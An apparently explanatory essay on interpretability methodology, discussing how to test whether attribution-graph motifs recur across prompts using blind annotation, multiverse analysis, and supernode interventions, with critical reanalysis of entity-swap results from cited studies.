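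One influential choice in the second dataset was whether to count women who said they were "dating or involved with only one partner" as single or as in a relationship. The effect mostly disappeared when they were counted as in a relationship. A feature that could belong to either "Texas" or "say Austin" poses the same problem. A blind annotator would have to choose one, and a single grouping would not show whether the result depended on that choice.

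For two attribution graphs, a small multiverse analysis might combine three pruning thresholds, two transcoders, two annotators, two levels of description and two cut-offs for drawing arrows. That makes 48 comparisons but requires only four manual groupings per graph, one for each combination of annotator and transcoder. The researchers could then report how many of the 48 comparisons show the two graphs resembling each other more than nearly all the control pairs do. A motif that passes this test in 45 comparisons is much more convincing than one that passes in 10, although the comparisons overlap too much to count as 48 separate tests.

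### The objection from lost context

An analyst might object that blinding removes the information needed for good grouping. Patel and colleagues note that people tracing circuits often work backwards from the output and use the prompt and surrounding features as well as example texts. An annotator who didn't know the prompt would probably leave the polysemantic "synergy" feature out of the "Michael Jordan" supernode, and might miss part of the mechanism.

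This is a serious drawback, and it could bias the comparison as well as add noise. If features with several meanings matter more on one prompt than on the other, blind annotators could create a false difference between the graphs.

But analysts can explore graphs without blinding and use blinding only for confirmation. An analyst would study the Dallas and Oakland graphs using every available clue, then describe the proposed motif in enough detail for someone else to recognise it. Blind annotators would then look for the motif in graphs the analyst has never seen. Many of these graphs could come from the 100 capital prompts of Patel and colleagues, mixed with graphs from control prompts.

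Annotators in this second stage can know what the motif looks like, as long as they don't know which graphs should contain it. Similarly, a radiologist in a drug trial knows what a tumour looks like, but not which patients received the drug. The written definition would preserve much of the skilled analyst's knowledge, including any rule for features with several meanings.

Better evidence about each feature can also supply some of the missing context. A coordinator could give blind annotators the kind of chart that exposed the mislabelled addition features, without telling them the hypothesis.

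The objection is harder to answer when a mechanism seems to occur on only one or two prompts, because there are no new graphs on which to confirm it. An analyst could produce some by rewording the prompts, but these would test only whether the motif still appears when the wording changes. Without new graphs, the proposed resemblance would remain exploratory, however carefully the analyst had grouped the features.

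## What interventions show about grouped features

Two annotators can agree on a group of features that the model does not use as a unit. Researchers test a group in the real model by suppressing or amplifying all its features together, then measuring the effect on later groups and on the output.

### How researchers test a supernode

For the acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues set every feature in a supernode to the negative of its normal activation, reversing its usual effect. They then measured the change in the model's output and the total activation of each later supernode as a fraction of its normal value. Suppressing either the "Digital" or the "Analytics" group reduced the activation of the "say DA_" group, as expected from the graph.

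Cross-layer features make this harder because each one writes to many layers. If the software added its change at each layer in turn, layer 3 would receive both its own change and the effects of the change at layer 2. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this double counting with constrained patching. They calculate the altered MLP outputs in advance for a range of layers, hold them at those values, and let the model compute the later layers. Attention patterns stay fixed throughout.

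These tests can support specific claims. On the Michael Jordan prompt, suppressing either the "sport" or the "Michael Jordan" group strongly affected the answer but had less effect on the other group. This fits the graph, in which the two groups affect the answer by parallel routes.

The addition study shows that a graph can correctly predict which part of an answer will change without predicting the new answer. For 36 + 59, the graph has one pathway for the last digit and another for the sum's approximate size. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as it would for 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. A test that checks only whether the last digit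 changes would count both results as successes.

### Why some effects are almost guaranteed

Suppose a graph shows group A driving B, which drives C. If researchers suppress A and B falls, this is weak evidence for the graph, because with attention frozen, the experiment uses the same linear connection from A to B that the software used to calculate the edge. Ameisen and colleagues say this makes direct effects nearly certain to match the graph, and guarantees a match when the patching range ends at B's layer. The informative results are the indirect effects on C and the model's answer.

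Researchers usually try an intervention over several layer ranges and use the range with the largest effect, which favours a positive result. If ten ranges had only independent random effects, the largest would on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean.

Researchers also choose how strong an intervention is, and Ameisen and colleagues call their choices somewhat ad hoc. They often need negative multiples of a feature's activation to change the answer, and they often add missing features at well above their usual activations. Suppressing the one-feature "say _A" group at a strength of −1 had only a minor effect on the acronym, but the effect was visible at −5. Two prompts could therefore seem to differ, or to match, because researchers used different strengths.

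Ameisen and colleagues describe their validation as very coarse, since it mostly checks whether whole groups of features push later groups and outputs in the expected direction. Their graphs make much finer predictions, including how strongly each feature affects every later one.

They did test single features more systematically. On 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in turn and compared the change in each later feature with the influence between the two in the graph. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.72, where 1 means identical rankings. This is good evidence that the graph can be used to identify which features affect which others most. But the comparison left out the sign of each effect, and it did not cover supernodes or effects on the answer.

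The substitute model's predictions also get worse with distance from a disturbance. One layer later, its changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the real model's, but the differences grew considerably over later layers, so an arrow from an early group to a late one needs its own test.

### Entity swaps and their baselines

Birardi and Paulo ran a much larger set of interventions, with attention free to change. Each swap suppressed one entity's groups and amplified another's, and it succeeded if the second entity's answer appeared in the model's next few words. They compared the labelled groups with two baselines:

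- **Matched random sets** have the same number of features in each layer as the labelled groups, but none of these features come from a relevant supernode.
- **Influence-matched sets** contain the most influential features in each graph, up to the same total influence as the labelled groups.

The table gives the percentage of successful swaps. Every column includes a search for the best amplification strength.

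| Prompt type | Pairs | Labelled groups, best combination | Labelled groups, all three | Random sets | Influence-matched sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 43.1% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Books | 90 | 77.8% | 15.6% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Products | 132 | 41.7% | 25.8% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Paintings | 90 | 18.9% | 11.1% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The labelled groups did slightly better on books than on US capitals, but much worse on products and paintings. The influence-matched test for paintings covered only 56 pairs, and the labelled groups' advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.23).

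The headline figure of 72.8% comes from a wider search than the one used for the baselines. For each pair of states, Birardi and Paulo tried the city, state and capital groups separately, in pairs and all together, and counted the best result. They made three attempts per pair with random sets and one with influence-matched sets, without trying such combinations. It is fairer to compare the random sets with all three labelled groups together. For US capitals, the figures are then 43.1% for the labelled groups and 0.7% for the random sets, which is still a very large gap.

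Using the same combination of groups for every pair also gives a more cautious estimate. The state and capital groups together succeeded on 43.6% of US pairs at the default strength. Birardi and Paulo chose this combination from only seven options, compared over 2,450 pairs, so luck can't have raised the figure much. At least one setting worked for 72.8% of pairs, but a researcher would not know which setting to use before trying it.

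The results for random sets are also inconsistent. An appendix table gives them a 4.6% success rate on US capitals at the default strength, but the reported rate for the best of three sets at several strengths is only 0.7%. A best result can't be worse than the average of the attempts it was chosen from. The inconsistency doesn't affect the main conclusion, because even 4.6% is far below the labelled groups' 31.4% at the same strength.

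At the default strength, the random sets removed the original answer in 83.4% of US swaps, compared with 92.8% for the labelled groups, and they removed it more often than the labelled groups in the other three domains. Disturbing enough features can stop a model from giving its usual answer, whatever those features represent, so changing the answer to a particular new one is much stronger evidence that a group has the role its label suggests.

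Some failed swaps also reveal problems with labels. When Birardi and Paulo tried to change the model's answer from Vermont's capital to Kansas's, it produced "Hutchinson", another city in Kansas, instead of "Topeka". They suggest that the "Kansas" features represent cities in Kansas more generally. Similarly, amplifying the company group for Oculus produced the product name "Rift" instead of the founder's name.

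### Different groupings that pass the same test

Human-made groups were available only for the Dallas graph. Birardi and Paulo therefore tried to change the answer for each of the other 49 states to "Austin", using different sets of features from the Dallas graph:

| Dallas features amplified | Average number per attempt | Successful states out of 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic groups | 96.5 | 40 |
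| Human groups | 4.0 | 38 |
| 100 most influential features | 100 | 6 |
| 21 most influential features | 21 | 3 |
| 200 most influential features | 200 | 1 |
| Human-selected features, shuffled labels | 3.4 | 0 |

Their main text calls the set with no successes a random control, but the appendix shows that it was the human-selected features with shuffled labels. Its failure suggests that the labels helped the program choose which of those features to amplify.

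The automatic and human groups did about equally well on the swap test, although the automatic ones amplified about 24 times as many features. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that a group has the right boundaries. If four features can produce the new answer, a group of those four will pass, and so will a larger group that adds many harmless ones. The two groupings would give quite different diagrams and overlaps with another graph, but the test results can't show which is better.

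A third choice of features also passed, under different rules. In an earlier version of the experiment, Birardi and Paulo gave the most influential features the labels from the automatic grouping, which let the program try different combinations of them. The top 21, 100 and 200 features then succeeded on 63%, 69% and 82% of states, compared with 6%, 12% and 2% without the labels and combinations. A useful extra baseline would divide the influential features into three random groups and try all seven combinations, to separate the benefit of meaningful labels from that of more attempts.

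The comparison also never tests human groups on both sides, because every row used the automatic grouping to choose which features to suppress in the original state's graph. The two Dallas groupings seem to use different dictionaries, so the similar success rates may reflect the dictionaries as well as how people and programs group features.

Researchers could test a group's boundaries by splitting it and intervening on each part. If half of a "Texas" group has the full effect and the other half has none, the group is probably too broad. One of Birardi and Paulo's experiments suggests that an effect can also depend on many features. When they tried to change other companies' founders to Facebook's, intervening on all 67 features sometimes worked, but intervening on only the 1, 3, 5 or 10 most influential never did. But they tried these small sets only at strengths of 20 or more, and other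 subsets might have worked.

### A group can matter on two prompts in different ways

Patel and colleagues tested the state and country groups that their program found on the capital prompts. Switching a group off lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling its activation raised it. Both effects occurred on prompts the model had answered correctly and on those it had got wrong. The increases are more informative than the decreases, because almost any large disturbance can lower the probability of a correct answer.

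The result supports the claim that each prompt's state or country group affects its answer. Two prompts share a motif only if the groups within each prompt also affect one another, and the answer, in similar ways. For example, the model could use the state group in one prompt to find the capital, and in another only to rule out cities in other states.

The steering results in *ADAG* show how much a group's effect can vary. On the Dallas question, switching off the "Dallas Texas" cluster reduced the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Most other clusters had little effect. But the appendix repeats the test on the questions about California and Georgia, so the same clusters can be compared across three prompts. The top row below gives the median over all the clusters tested on each prompt, as an approximate baseline:

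| Cluster switched off | "Austin" | "Sacramento" | "Atlanta" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median cluster | 96.5% | 93.6% | 31.0% |
| "capital city first token" | At most 0.2% | At most 0.5% | At most 0.2% |
| "capital city initiation" | 87.9% | 93.8% | 15.9% |
| "state name bias" | 94.1% | 74.2% | 43.6% |
| "not[southern capitals]" | 98.4% | Not in the graph | 26.6% |

Removing the "capital city first token" cluster affects the Georgia question in the same way as the other two. The other clusters have less consistent effects. Removing "capital city initiation" makes two of the answers less likely and leaves the third almost unchanged. Removing "state name bias" makes "Sacramento" less likely but "Atlanta" more likely. The label "not[southern capitals]" suggests that the cluster suppresses both Austin and Atlanta, so removing it should make both answers more likely, yet "Atlanta" becomes slightly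 less likely.

Each prompt's diagram could show all these clusters under the same names. The names would be accurate in that the clusters contain the same neurons, but they would hide differences in what those neurons do. This comparison doesn't test the clusters on new prompts, because *ADAG* used all three prompts to form them.

### Predicting the effects on a second prompt

To test whether two prompts share a motif, researchers can use interventions on one to predict the results on the other. For the Dallas and Oakland prompts, the test could have five steps:

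1. Choose the groups, layer ranges and strengths on the Dallas prompt. Suppress each group and record the effects on later groups and on the answer.
2. Write down these effects as predictions for Oakland, with a rule for finding the corresponding groups.
3. Have a blind annotator apply the rule to the Oakland graph.
4. Repeat the interventions on Oakland with the same settings, and compare the sign and size of every effect with the predictions.
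5. Compare the same predictions with the results on control prompts.

A group with the same features in both graphs can stay unchanged. The Texas and California groups contain different features, so the researchers need a fixed rule for choosing them, such as "features for the state that contains the city". If attention is frozen, they should also leave direct effects out of the score, because those effects will almost certainly match each graph.

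Log-odds, or `ln(p / (1 − p))`, are a reasonable scale for measuring effects on the answer because they work for both confident and uncertain predictions. In the *ADAG* table, switching off "capital city initiation" lowers the probability of "Austin" by 8.6 percentage points and "Atlanta" by 15.1, relative to the median cluster. In log-odds, "Austin" falls more, by 1.33 compared with 0.87 for "Atlanta", because a probability that starts near 100% needs a larger change in log-odds to fall by the same number of percentage points.

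Here is an example with invented changes in log-odds. The control is the decoy prompt about the Dallas football team:

| Group suppressed | Prediction from Dallas | Oakland | Football prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | −1.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 |
| State | −2.0 | −1.8 | −0.2 |
| Requested item (capital or team) | −1.5 | −0.3 | −1.6 |
| Average error | | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Every sign matches on both prompts, so the control would get a perfect score on a test of signs alone. The sizes are more informative. Oakland matches the predictions for the city and state groups but not for the requested item, and its average error is only slightly smaller than the control's. These results would support a shared dependence on the state, but not a claim that the whole diagram recurs.

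The signs of the effects would be more useful if researchers predicted that some would be zero or positive. For instance, if the state and capital groups belong to parallel routes, suppressing one should leave the other almost unchanged. Researchers could also suppress individual members of a group. Suppressing b alone would distinguish the chain (a to b to c) from the fork (a to b and a to c), but suppressing b and c together would not.

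Even a good prediction won't be exact, since the graphs predict distant effects poorly on a single prompt. Testing a reworded version of the Dallas prompt would show how much accuracy is realistic. An error of 0.5 on Oakland would be quite good if the average error on the reworded prompt were 0.4, but would suggest a real difference between the Dallas and Oakland prompts if that average were 0.1.

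According to Birardi and Paulo, Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen (2026) took a related approach, using two falsifiable conditions to study whether models plan rhyming words. Features must predict the word before the model writes it, and they must causally affect whether the model writes it. Meeting both conditions on two poems would show planning in each, but the plans could still affect the intermediate words differently.

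Birardi and Paulo's swaps could provide a partial test of prediction without any new groups. They found that the best combination of groups depended largely on the target state and often worked for many source states. For each target, researchers could choose the combination and strength using half of the source states, then measure how often that setting works on the other half.
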